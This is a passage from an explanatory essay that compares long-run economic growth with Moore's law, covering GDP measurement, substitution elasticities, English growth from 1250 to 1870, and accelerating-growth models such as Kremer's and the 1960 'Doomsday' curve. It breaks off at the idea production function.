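# Long-run economic growth and Moore's law: how their rates compare, whether either can last, and what sustained exponential gains in machine capability would mean for society

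## Growth rates, doubling times and what each curve measures

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services a country produces. In the United States, income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electronic switches from which engineers build processors. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a chip engineer who published the first version of it in 1965. It describes a trend in one industry and is not a law of physics.

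The economy and computing have both grown roughly exponentially for long periods, but computing has grown much faster. People compare them because the economy might begin to grow at a rate closer to that of computing if artificial intelligence (AI) lets computers do more and more of the work. Whether this would happen depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what each curve measures.

### Growth rates and doubling times

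A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given period, here always a year. Growth is exponential when that percentage stays the same. The absolute gains then get larger, because the same percentage applies to a larger base. An income of $10,000 growing at 2 percent gains $200 in the first year. After 35 years it has reached $20,000 and gains $400 a year.

A quantity that grows at a steady rate takes the same time to double each time. This doubling time, in years, is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth per year. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the annual growth rate as a decimal. The shortcut is close at low rates but gives too short a time at high ones. At 30 percent growth, it gives 2.3 years, while the true figure is 2.6.

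| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 2.7 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 117 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | about 500,000 |
| 41 percent | 2 years | about 34 million |

The top row shows the long-run growth rate of the frontier economies, the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes, which cannot grow by copying others. Countries that can copy have sometimes grown 10 percent a year for a few decades, as China did. Explosive growth means growth of world output above 30 percent a year, a rate no economy has ever sustained. The bottom row shows Moore's law.

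Income that grows by 2 percent a year doubles a little over four times in 150 years and ends up about 19.5 times as high as it began. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, it doubles 25 times in 50 years and ends up about 34 million times as high. At that rate, it takes less than nine years to grow by the same factor as income does in 150. Small differences in growth rates also have large effects over long periods. If income had grown by 3 percent a year instead of 2, it would have risen 84-fold over the 150 years.

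Growth is accelerating (some writers say super-exponential) when the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose an economy doubles in 35 years, then in 17.5, then in 8.75, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The periods add up to 70 years, at the end of which the economy would in theory be infinitely large. No real quantity can do this, so a curve of that shape can describe a stretch of history, but growth must eventually fall below it.

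The distinction affects how we interpret the distant past, when growth was far slower than it is now. The record may show continuous acceleration, or it may show a few separate phases (foraging, farming, industry), each with its own growth rate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* considers the second reading as the main alternative to the first. Growth could speed up again under either reading. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from the phases to a possible next one, in which the economy would double about every two weeks or faster. Doubling every two weeks would make the economy about 67 million times larger in a year. The figure deserves little weight as a forecast because there are so few past transitions to generalise from, but it does illustrate that 2 percent growth is typical of only one period.

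### What GDP adds up

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of an economy's size. The official US definition, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, is the value of the goods and services that private industry and government produce, minus the value of those they use up in production. The subtraction prevents double counting. For example, the flour in a loaf of bread counts only as part of the loaf. GDP per person is a country's annual GDP, adjusted for inflation, divided by its population.

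Nobody can add haircuts to computers directly, so statisticians add up their values, and that is where prices come in. The economist Philip Trammell defines the growth of real consumption as an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. For an economy with two kinds of goods:

growth of the whole = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2)

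Suppose that people spend 2 percent of their money on a good whose quantity grows by 41 percent a year, the pace of Moore's law, and that everything else grows by 1.2 percent. The good adds 0.8 percentage points to economic growth, bringing the total to 2 percent. That is a large contribution for such a small share of spending, but the economy still grows far more slowly than the good does. If people spent half their money on the good, it would add more than 20 points.

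A fast-growing good could come to dominate the average if its share of spending keeps rising, which depends on its price. *Chain-weighting*, Steindel's 1995 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes an imaginary economy that produces only potato chips and computers. Between 1977 and 1992, potato chip output rises from 10,000 bags a year to 13,000, and the price of a bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Computer output doubles every five years, from one machine to eight, and the price halves each time, from $10,000 to $1,250.

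Over the fifteen years, this economy's output rose by 253 percent, or 8.8 percent a year, in 1977 prices, but by only 53 percent, or 2.9 percent a year, in 1992 prices. Both calculations use the same quantities of bags and computers. Growth is faster in 1977 prices because they value each of the eight computers of 1992 at $10,000, although one sold for $1,250 by then. Spending on computers stays at $10,000 a year while total spending rises, so their share of spending falls from a third to 18 percent even though their number rises eightfold.

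US statisticians valued output at the prices of a single base year until the mid-1990s, and the fall in computer prices made the practice untenable. Each time they moved the base year forward, their estimates of past growth fell. The move from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered estimated growth for 1982 to 1988 by 0.3 percentage points a year. They now compute each year's change using the prices of that year and the year before, then multiply the yearly changes together. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods* describes the procedure in detail. A simplified version gives growth of 108 percent, or 5 percent a year, in Steindel's two-product economy.

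Steindel gave a good example of why the newer method doesn't hide technical progress, though it can seem to. Suppose a factory makes widgets, which by 1995 sell for the same price as computers and take the same materials and labour to make. If the owner simply switches to making computers, nothing of economic importance has happened, but a statistician working in 1987 prices, when computers cost more than widgets, would record a jump in output. The price a buyer will pay for one more computer today is a better guide to its worth than the price a buyer would have paid years ago.

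The same reasoning also complicates any talk of 10 or 30 percent growth. Trammell argues that GDP and prosperity can diverge. With general-purpose robots that can build copies of themselves, he thinks, prosperity could explode by anyone's definition without an explosion in GDP, or GDP could explode without prosperity doing so. GDP growth is the best single measure available over ordinary stretches of time, but it is less dependable when the range of goods and their relative prices have changed beyond recognition.

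### Where growth comes from and who receives the income

Output can grow because people put in more labour or because they have more capital, which means machines, buildings, software and other lasting assets. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left after counting both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the output of US private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent, and combined input grew by 1.7 percent. TFP accounts for the remaining 0.8 percent (the figures differ by a tenth because of rounding). Because TFP is a remainder, it includes better management and data errors as well as new technology. It also leaves out some of technology's effect, because the better computers a firm buys count as capital.

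The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other assets. In a simple model where labour and capital are the only inputs, the two shares add up to one. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, treat a roughly constant labour share as one of the two regularities of the industrial age, along with steady growth of output per person. The labour share has become less constant, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent in US businesses outside farming, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

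When one input becomes extremely plentiful, the effect on growth and on these shares depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Trammell and Korinek explain it through prices. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, and buyers raise its relative quantity by half a percent in response, the elasticity is 0.5. If they raise it by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2. For left and right shoes it is zero, because nobody buys spare left shoes when they get cheaper.

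A hypothetical office starts with one unit of computing and one of human labour, and produces one unit of output. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, 100 times as much computing with the same labour raises output to 1.98. With 100 million times as much computing, output is still just short of 2, because the work that only people can do limits it. If the elasticity is 2, computing can stand in for people, and output rises to 30 with 100 times as much computing and to about 25 million with 100 million times as much.

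These figures come from a standard formula, here with equal weights on the two inputs:

Y = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Y is output, C is computing, L is labour and ε is the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. If ε is below one, both inputs are essential and the scarcer one limits output. If ε is above one, output can grow without limit even when only one input grows.

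The division of income changes just as sharply. In this example, computing and labour start with half the income each. After the hundredfold increase in computing, its owners receive about 1 percent of the income if the elasticity is 0.5, and 91 percent if it is 2. When the elasticity is below one, an input's share of income falls as it becomes abundant, and the share going to inputs that have stayed scarce rises.

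Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same logic to tasks. If the elasticity between tasks is below one and a firm can perform every task but one in infinite quantity, its output equals the output of the remaining task. Economists use the term "weak links" for essential tasks that improve slowly and so hold back output, however fast the others improve. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and Trammell and Korinek also read the evidence as pointing to a value well below one. All of this evidence comes from economies in which machines could do only some of the work. Trammell and Korinek point out that the elasticity can change over time, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about whether it will.

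### Components, computation and capability

Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip. A chip with twice as many transistors need not do twice as much work, since speed also depends on how often the transistors switch and how designers arrange them. Engineers measure that work, called computation, in arithmetic operations. Price-performance is the computation per second that a dollar buys. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and it can rise without any technical progress if a company buys more chips and runs them for longer.

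Writers readily switch between transistor counts and computing power. In the abstract of his working paper, Jones writes that desktop computer users have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. In the published article, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he writes that they have 100 million times the computing power. The switch does little harm at this level of rounding. A factor of 100 million is between 26 and 27 doublings, which take about 53 years at two years each, roughly the time from the early 1970s to the present. Over shorter periods, the two measures can diverge. Jones's point that these users have not become 100 million times more productive holds for either measure.

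Capability is what a machine can do, as measured by tasks or tests, and it has no natural unit. Suppose a program's score on a test rises from 90 to 99 percent. Its score has grown by a tenth, while its errors have fallen to a tenth of their former number. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither gives *the* growth rate of the program's ability. A program that scores above 50 percent can never double its score on that test, however much it improves. Any claim that AI capability grows exponentially is therefore a claim about one scale, so it matters who chose the scale and why.

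Even a sound measure of capability would not translate directly into GDP, because prices also change. AI revenue has grown only moderately relative to capability, since the price of a given level of capability falls almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) discusses a paper that makes this argument and notes the same pattern in semiconductors, whose share of GDP stayed modest for decades while the amount of computing they delivered grew enormously.

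So the growth rate of transistor counts does not directly measure growth in computation, still less in capability or national output. Comparing the two records therefore raises three questions. The first is whether fast growth in a single input can lift the whole economy, which depends on the input's share of spending and on how well it can replace inputs that grow slowly. The second is whether either trend can last, given the resources needed to sustain it. The third is what would change if the economy itself grew faster. At 2 percent growth, output doubles about every 35 years, or once in a working life. It would double about every 23 years at 3 percent, every seven years at 10 percent and every 2.6 years at 30 percent.

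## 1250 to 1870: how sustained growth began in England

Growth of 2 percent a year is recent. England, the first country to industrialise, has unusually rich economic records. They show that wages rose and fell for centuries without lasting gain. In the 1630s a building labourer's pay bought about as much as it had around 1300.

### The Malthusian economy

The economist Thomas Malthus described the mechanism behind this pattern in 1798. If someone invents a better plough in a farming country with a fixed amount of land, each worker produces more and wages rise. With more to live on, people marry earlier and have more children, and fewer die of hunger and disease. As the population grows, people have to farm poorer soil and work each field harder, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Wages fall until the population stops growing. The country now has more people,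 but they earn about as much as people did before the new plough. Economists call this tendency of wages to return to a very low level the "iron law of wages".

A plague has the opposite effect. It leaves the survivors with more land each, so they earn more. Wages are therefore a poor guide to productivity in such an economy, since they can double without any technical progress and can stagnate despite it when the population is growing.

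### Separating productivity from population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, worked out how productivity in England changed between 1250 and 1870. By productivity they mean total factor productivity. They start from the wage that employers would pay in an economy where land and labour produce everything:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

W is the real wage (the wage adjusted for prices), A is productivity, Z is land and L is the number of workers. The number α measures how strongly wages fall as the number of workers rises. If α is 0.7, 1 percent more workers lowers the wage by about 0.7 percent. Because land is fixed, anyone who knows wages, population and α can solve for changes in productivity.

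They used a wage series by the economic historian Gregory Clark for unskilled building workers, who had more freedom to choose their work than peasants bound to a lord. Their population figures from 1540 onward come from earlier work by historical demographers. For the years before 1540, they used village and manor records that Clark had compiled. They couldn't use his population totals because he had calculated them using assumptions about productivity.

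One estimate of α comes from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and killed about a third of the population. Wages had not caused the plague, so the change in wages that followed mostly reflects the loss of workers. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. The comparison skips the 1350s because a law of 1351 had capped wages at their level before the plague. Estimating α from the whole record, using a full model of how population responds to income, gave similar results.

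Repeated plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would have predicted, which suggests that productivity had begun to grow.

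Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity in 1850 was 95 percent higher than in 1500. The English data are also compatible with growth of up to about 1 percent per decade before 1600, so they can't rule out the roughly 0.4 percent per decade that world population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. At that rate, productivity would double in about 1,700 years. The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600 in every version of their model, but in the simplest version the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 59 percent.

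The results barely change with other wage series or population estimates. If people also worked more days a year after 1600, as some historians believe, the growth rates rise to 3 and 6 percent per decade. The estimates also assume that employers paid workers the full value of what they added to output, which is a weaker point. Underpayment by a constant fraction would not affect the growth rates. But if employers paid a fifth too little in 1600 and the full amount by 1800, the simple equation would show productivity growth of about 1 percent per decade that never happened, which is half the estimated rate. According to the paper, any such error is probably small because labour markets changed slowly.

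By contrast, Clark's own series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the gap between his series and theirs to an error in his best-known version, which made productivity appear to fall by more than a fifth between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark later corrected the error, but his newer series still shows no long-run gain. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate is easier to reconcile with other evidence, such as an independent finding that farm productivity more than doubled between 1500 and 1850.

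### How coal took the place of land

Before industrialisation, land limited the English economy because it supplied most of the energy as well as the food. In 1560 draught animals, people and firewood provided 88 percent of the energy used in England and Wales, and all three needed fields or forests. Smelting 10,000 tons of iron took the wood of 100,000 acres, according to the historian E. A. Wrigley. Coal needed very little land. Between 1700 and 1850 energy use rose almost elevenfold, from 169 to 1,835 petajoules a year. Coal accounted for nearly all of the increase, while energy from all other sources combined rose only from 85 to 146 petajoules. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal Britain mined in 1800 would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, about a quarter of the country. By the 1820s it would have taken an area as large as the whole island.

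To allow for this change, Bouscasse and colleagues added capital to their model and let the importance of each input vary after 1760:

output = A × land^α × capital^β × labour^(1 − α − β)

They estimate that α, which here measures the importance of land in production, fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. They infer this from rents. Labour and capital grew enormously after 1760. If land had remained as important as before, competition for it would have driven rents up just as fast, but rents rose only modestly.

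Suppose a country doubles its workers and capital, with no more land and no change in A. Output rises by 38 percent if α is 0.54 and by 64 percent if α is 0.29. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, so the fall in α had a large effect. If α is held constant, productivity must grow by 16 percent per decade after 1800 to explain why wages rose despite the growing population, compared with only 5 percent if α is allowed to fall. The paper therefore attributes much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land.

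This is partly a matter of classification, as Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge. The steam engine was a technical advance in any ordinary sense, and in a simpler model all its effects would count as productivity. Their model shows more specifically that it made a scarce input less necessary, much as machines might one day make human labour less necessary.

The declining importance of land also weakened the iron law of wages, by which population growth drives wages back down. Even before 1760 this process was slow. A doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. A society with modest technical progress could therefore enjoy high wages for centuries, which may explain episodes such as the golden age of Holland. With land as important as it was before 1760, productivity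 growth of 6 percent per decade would have raised wages fourfold before population growth stopped the rise. With land only as important as it was in 1860, the same productivity growth would have raised them 18-fold.

Evidence on coal from outside England comes from the growth of cities. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) measured how far 2,147 European cities were from the nearest of 124 major coalfields, and compared the growth of near and distant cities between 1300 and 1900. Closeness to coal made no difference to a city's growth before 1750, but afterwards the nearer cities grew substantially faster. The comparison allowed for differences between countries and for geography, including access to the sea and the suitability of the soil for potatoes. Because people might have looked for coal near cities that were already growing, the study also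 used distance to rock from the Carboniferous period, where coal usually lies. The published article (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2021) reported the same pattern.

The working paper attributes about 60 percent of the growth of Europe's city population from 1750 to 1900 to the new technologies that used coal. The timing is strong evidence that coal influenced where industry grew. The 60 percent figure is a less reliable measure of how much coal added to overall growth. If coal towns grew partly by drawing people and businesses away from other cities, the figure would overstate coal's effect on the total. City size is also only an indirect measure of income.

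Sceptics point out that people would have found substitutes for coal. Clark and David Jacks estimated that importing Baltic timber instead of burning coal would have cost Britain no more than 4 percent of GDP even in the 1860s, though Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* notes that the exercise is speculative, and Baltic forests would have been under strain by then. Water power also remained important for a long time. Steam engines supplied about a fifth of Britain's installed power in 1800, just under half in 1830 and 90 percent in 1870, a slow spread that economists later compared with that of computers. Coal made up a small share of costs in industries such as textiles, but this doesn't settle the argument, since the share was small partly because coal was so cheap. Around 1880 British cotton mills burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton. Coal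 probably mattered little to the early growth of textiles but a great deal to growth after 1830, when Britain came to use too much of it for wood or water to replace.

### Engels' pause

In the early decades of industrialisation, output per worker grew but wages hardly did. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused British manufacturers of enriching themselves at their workers' expense. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent.

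Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. Industry needed machines and growing towns needed houses, and in his model labour was a very poor substitute for either, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. Capital was scarce, so its owners could earn high returns. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, and capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent. Workers saved almost nothing, so nearly all investment came from profits and rents. Higher profits paid for more investment, and by the mid-nineteenth century there was enough capital for wages to rise in line with output.

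Bouscasse and colleagues treat land as the scarce input. Rapid population growth pushed wages down while rising productivity pushed them up, and between 1730 and 1800 the two effects roughly cancelled out. Population growth also matters in Allen's model. Without it, the pause disappeared because there were fewer new workers to house and equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so he concludes that population growth alone can't have caused the pause.

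The accounts also rest on different wage data. Wages in Allen's data stagnate mainly between 1800 and 1840, but Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's data, in which wages rise by almost half between 1780 and 1840. Their explanation is therefore more convincing for the eighteenth century than for the decades Engels wrote about.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) doubts that workers' share of income fell at all. He recalculated Allen's 46 percent and got 39. With newer GDP estimates, he found that output per worker rose by only 15.9 percent between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by 11.6 percent, which left little growth for capitalists to take. He also argues that using the wrong prices had exaggerated the loss to workers. The labour share depends on wages relative to the prices of what the country produces, not the cost of living,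 and British products such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper. Measured this way, the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. Profits did take a growing share of income, as Allen found, but at the expense of landowners.

Crafts agrees that population growth held wages back. The population grew about 0.36 percent a year before 1770 and 1.13 percent a year from 1770 to 1820, while the older economy could support growth of a little under 0.5 percent without a fall in wages. By 1820 Britain had 35 percent more people than growth at that limit would have produced. In earlier centuries an excess that large would have cut wages by about a quarter, so a rise of 11.6 percent was a good result. On Crafts's figures, Engels' pause is mainly an example of slow productivity growth, though several economists have cited it as a precedent for what AI could do to workers.

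### How slow the revolution was

Economists once thought that growth during the Industrial Revolution was much faster than they do now. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830 at 1.3 percent. Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates of British growth sharply downward in the 1980s and early 1990s, largely because an older index had given cotton and iron about twice the weight they should have had. Cotton output grew by 2,200 percent between 1770 and 1815 and iron output by 350 percent, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 percent. Cotton, like computing later, was a small part of the economy that grew extremely fast.

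The most detailed series available adds up the output of farms, industry and services from 1270 onwards. Its estimates for farming are acreage multiplied by yields, based on manor accounts for the Middle Ages, inventories of dead farmers' estates for the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and farm accounts after that. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) extends the record back to 1086 with the Domesday Book, a survey of landed property ordered by William the Conqueror. GDP per person grew by 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870.

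| Measure and source | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (Broadberry) | 1086–1700 | 0.13 percent | about 530 years |
| GDP per person (Broadberry) | 1700–1870 | 0.48 percent | about 145 years |
| Output per worker (Crafts) | 1770–1830 | just under 0.4 percent | about 180 years |
| Output per worker (Allen) | 1830–1860 | 1.12 percent | about 60 years |
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 1600–1800 | 0.2 percent | about 350 years |
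| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 1810–1860 | 0.5 percent | about 140 years |

Income per person grew 0.48 percent a year over the 170 years that included the Industrial Revolution, reaching only about 2.3 times its initial level. At the later rate of 2 percent, the same increase takes 42 years. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) describes growth as accelerating gradually and rejects the older idea of a "take-off".

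Total output grew much faster than output per person because the population was growing so quickly. It was new for population and output per person to rise together. GDP per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the half-century after the Black Death, but the earlier gains had come from having fewer people on the same land, which could not continue indefinitely. Britain also had fewer and milder years of falling income than other countries. In Broadberry's view, this mattered more to Britain's lead over its rivals than rapid growth did.

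The GDP series and the wage-based estimates partly disagree. GDP per person stayed roughly level from 1400 to 1650, even after the population began to recover, while daily wages fell steeply. An increase in the number of days worked per year could explain part of the difference. According to one set of estimates, people worked far fewer days after the Black Death and returned to the earlier level by the early seventeenth century, so annual incomes would have fallen less than daily pay. Still, both records show growth under way before the age of steam.

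### What caused it

Institutions are among the most disputed causes. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for growth by limiting the Crown's power and making property more secure. The dates fit this theory poorly, because in the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity rose by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680, and its growth rate hardly changed afterwards. But the same model gives a 27 percent chance that growth began only after 1680, so the dates alone don't rule the theory out. Earlier changes, such as the end of serfdom and small farmers' stronger rights over their land, fit the dates better. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson suggest that growth and political reform reinforced each other, as Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights.

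Allen gives more weight to prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour by burning coal. The same machine could lose money in a country with low wages and expensive fuel. This helps explain why Britain industrialised first and which technologies it developed, but the high wages themselves depended on earlier growth in the seventeenth century.

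Other historians, including Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey, argue that growth began when people came to believe that science and reason could improve their lives. Printing and rising literacy spread such ideas in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, roughly when growth began. But a change in culture has no clear starting date, so productivity estimates are a weak test of this theory.

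## 1870 to 1970: steady growth of two percent after millennia of acceleration

Between 1700 and 1870 British income per person grew by about half a percent a year. In the United States, which overtook Britain around 1900, income per person has grown about four times as fast, at a nearly constant rate for almost a century and a half. Jones plots average American income from about 1880 onwards, and it stays close to a line rising 2.0 percent a year. The Great Depression pushed income far below the line in the 1930s, but the gap closed within about a decade.

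During those years Americans adopted electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones, and none of these raised the growth rate for long. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them, with each new technology making up for the fading gains from earlier ones. We can't confirm this from the record, because we can't observe how the American economy would have grown without electricity. If he is right, a technology can be very important without changing the growth rate.

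The growth rate rose for a long time before it became steady. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, puts growth in income per person at 0.5 percent a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2 percent at the end. The rate rose far more over thousands of years, and economists have found that rise easier to explain than the steadiness that followed.

### World output since 10,000 BC

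Growth of total world output peaked after the Second World War. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates underlie most work on the subject, estimated it at 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973. Population growth contributed 1.9 percentage points and growth in income per person 2.9. World income per person rose faster than America's because Japan, western Europe and other regions were catching up. From 1973 to 1998 world output grew by 3.0 percent a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. That is 3.7 percent a year, with much of the growth coming from China and other poorer countries.

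For earlier periods, researchers multiply rough estimates of population by even rougher estimates of income per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The table uses Roodman's totals for 10,000 BC, 1820 and 2019. The totals for the dates in between are Kremer's population figures multiplied by Maddison's incomes.

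| Period | World output, start to end (1990 dollars) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | $1.6 billion to $79 billion | 0.04 percent | about 1,800 years |
| AD 1–1000 | $79 billion to $120 billion | 0.04 percent | about 1,700 years |
| 1000–1500 | $120 billion to $241 billion | 0.14 percent | about 500 years |
| 1500–1820 | $241 billion to $741 billion | 0.35 percent | about 200 years |
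| 1820–2019 | $741 billion to $73.6 trillion | 2.3 percent | about 30 years |

The doubling time falls from nearly two thousand years to thirty, so over the whole period world output grew faster than exponentially.

### How growth can feed on itself

The usual explanation starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. When more people share a field, each gets less of it, but any number of farmers can use a better way of rotating crops. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and a larger population contains more potential inventors.

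Kremer combines this with the Malthusian economy, in which better technology leads to more people and leaves income unchanged. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something in a given year, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Because income stays at subsistence, population grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. For example, if land has a weight of one third in production, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people. The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size, so a world with twice as many people grows twice as fast.

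A more general version lets the feedback be stronger or weaker:

x' = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the size of the population or economy, x' is the amount it gains per year, a is a constant and b is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^b. If b is zero, growth is exponential at the constant rate a. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as x grows. In Kremer's simplest case, b is one and the growth rate is proportional to x.

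To solve the equation, collect the terms in x on one side, which gives dx/x^(1+b) = a·dt, and integrate from a starting size x₀:

x = (x₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

The term in brackets shrinks by the same amount each year. Since x is that term raised to a negative power, x becomes infinite when the term reaches zero. This happens after 1/(b·r) years, where r is the initial growth rate.

If x starts out growing by 1 percent a year and b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x reaches infinity after 100 years. With weaker feedback, at b = 0.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and x still reaches infinity, but after 200 years.

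### Doomsday in November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois worked out such a date for the human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, noted that most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because their members compete for food. Human beings can communicate and cooperate, so they might do better in larger numbers. The engineers collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the accelerating curve to them:

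population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7 percent on average. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of almost exactly one, and on the curve, population becomes infinite late in 2026. The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November, and the margin of error is five and a half years. By the paper's calculation, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence of his time, and Charlemagne to within 300.

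For three decades, the real population was ahead of the curve.

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |

The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had been falling since 1968, when it peaked at 2.1 percent, and by 2020 it had halved. The comparison is a warning about curves of this kind, because the total kept matching the forecast long after the process behind it had changed.

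Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted to show that somebody would have to control births, and didn't expect the population to become infinite. They joked about a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to a little over two children. World fertility fell without one, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

### Kremer's evidence

The engineers had fitted a curve without an economic explanation. Kremer supplied one, that more people means more inventors, and tested it on 37 population estimates going back a million years. He compared each estimate with the population growth rate in the period that followed. Each additional billion people was associated with growth about 0.5 percentage points faster, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. Four of his five versions of the test gave slopes between 0.50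 and 0.55. The fifth, which used only evenly spaced dates, gave 1.11, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact and so could not share inventions. Technology and population both grew faster in those that started with more people. The theory doesn't predict this pattern among modern countries, because ideas now cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire when he wrote, but Belgians could use inventions from all over the world.

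The number of people is a more plausible source of the acceleration than technology building on itself regardless of population. Kremer showed that for technology alone to reproduce the historical pattern, its growth rate would have to rise with the cube of its level. That growth rate would then have increased eightfold when technology doubled after the war, and nothing close to that happened.

### Why the acceleration stopped

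Kremer's simplest model lets population adjust to technology instantly, but people can only have children so fast. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, output per person grows and incomes rise above subsistence. Extra income raises population growth when incomes are low, mainly because fewer people die, but families have fewer children when incomes are high. Parents with higher wages give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, and women's work in particular becomes better paid. Parents also spend more on educating each child.

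A growing population sped up invention until incomes rose, and higher incomes then lowered fertility. This broke the feedback loop, because more output no longer led to more people, even though more ideas still led to more output. A later report from Open Philanthropy dates this break to about 1880 and notes that growth stopped rising around 1900. The 1880 date fits the frontier economies better than the world as a whole, where population growth kept rising until the 1960s.

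What happens next depends on how people find ideas. Jones proposed an equation for this, known as the idea production function, which Kremer then generalised:

A' = g·L^λ·A^φ

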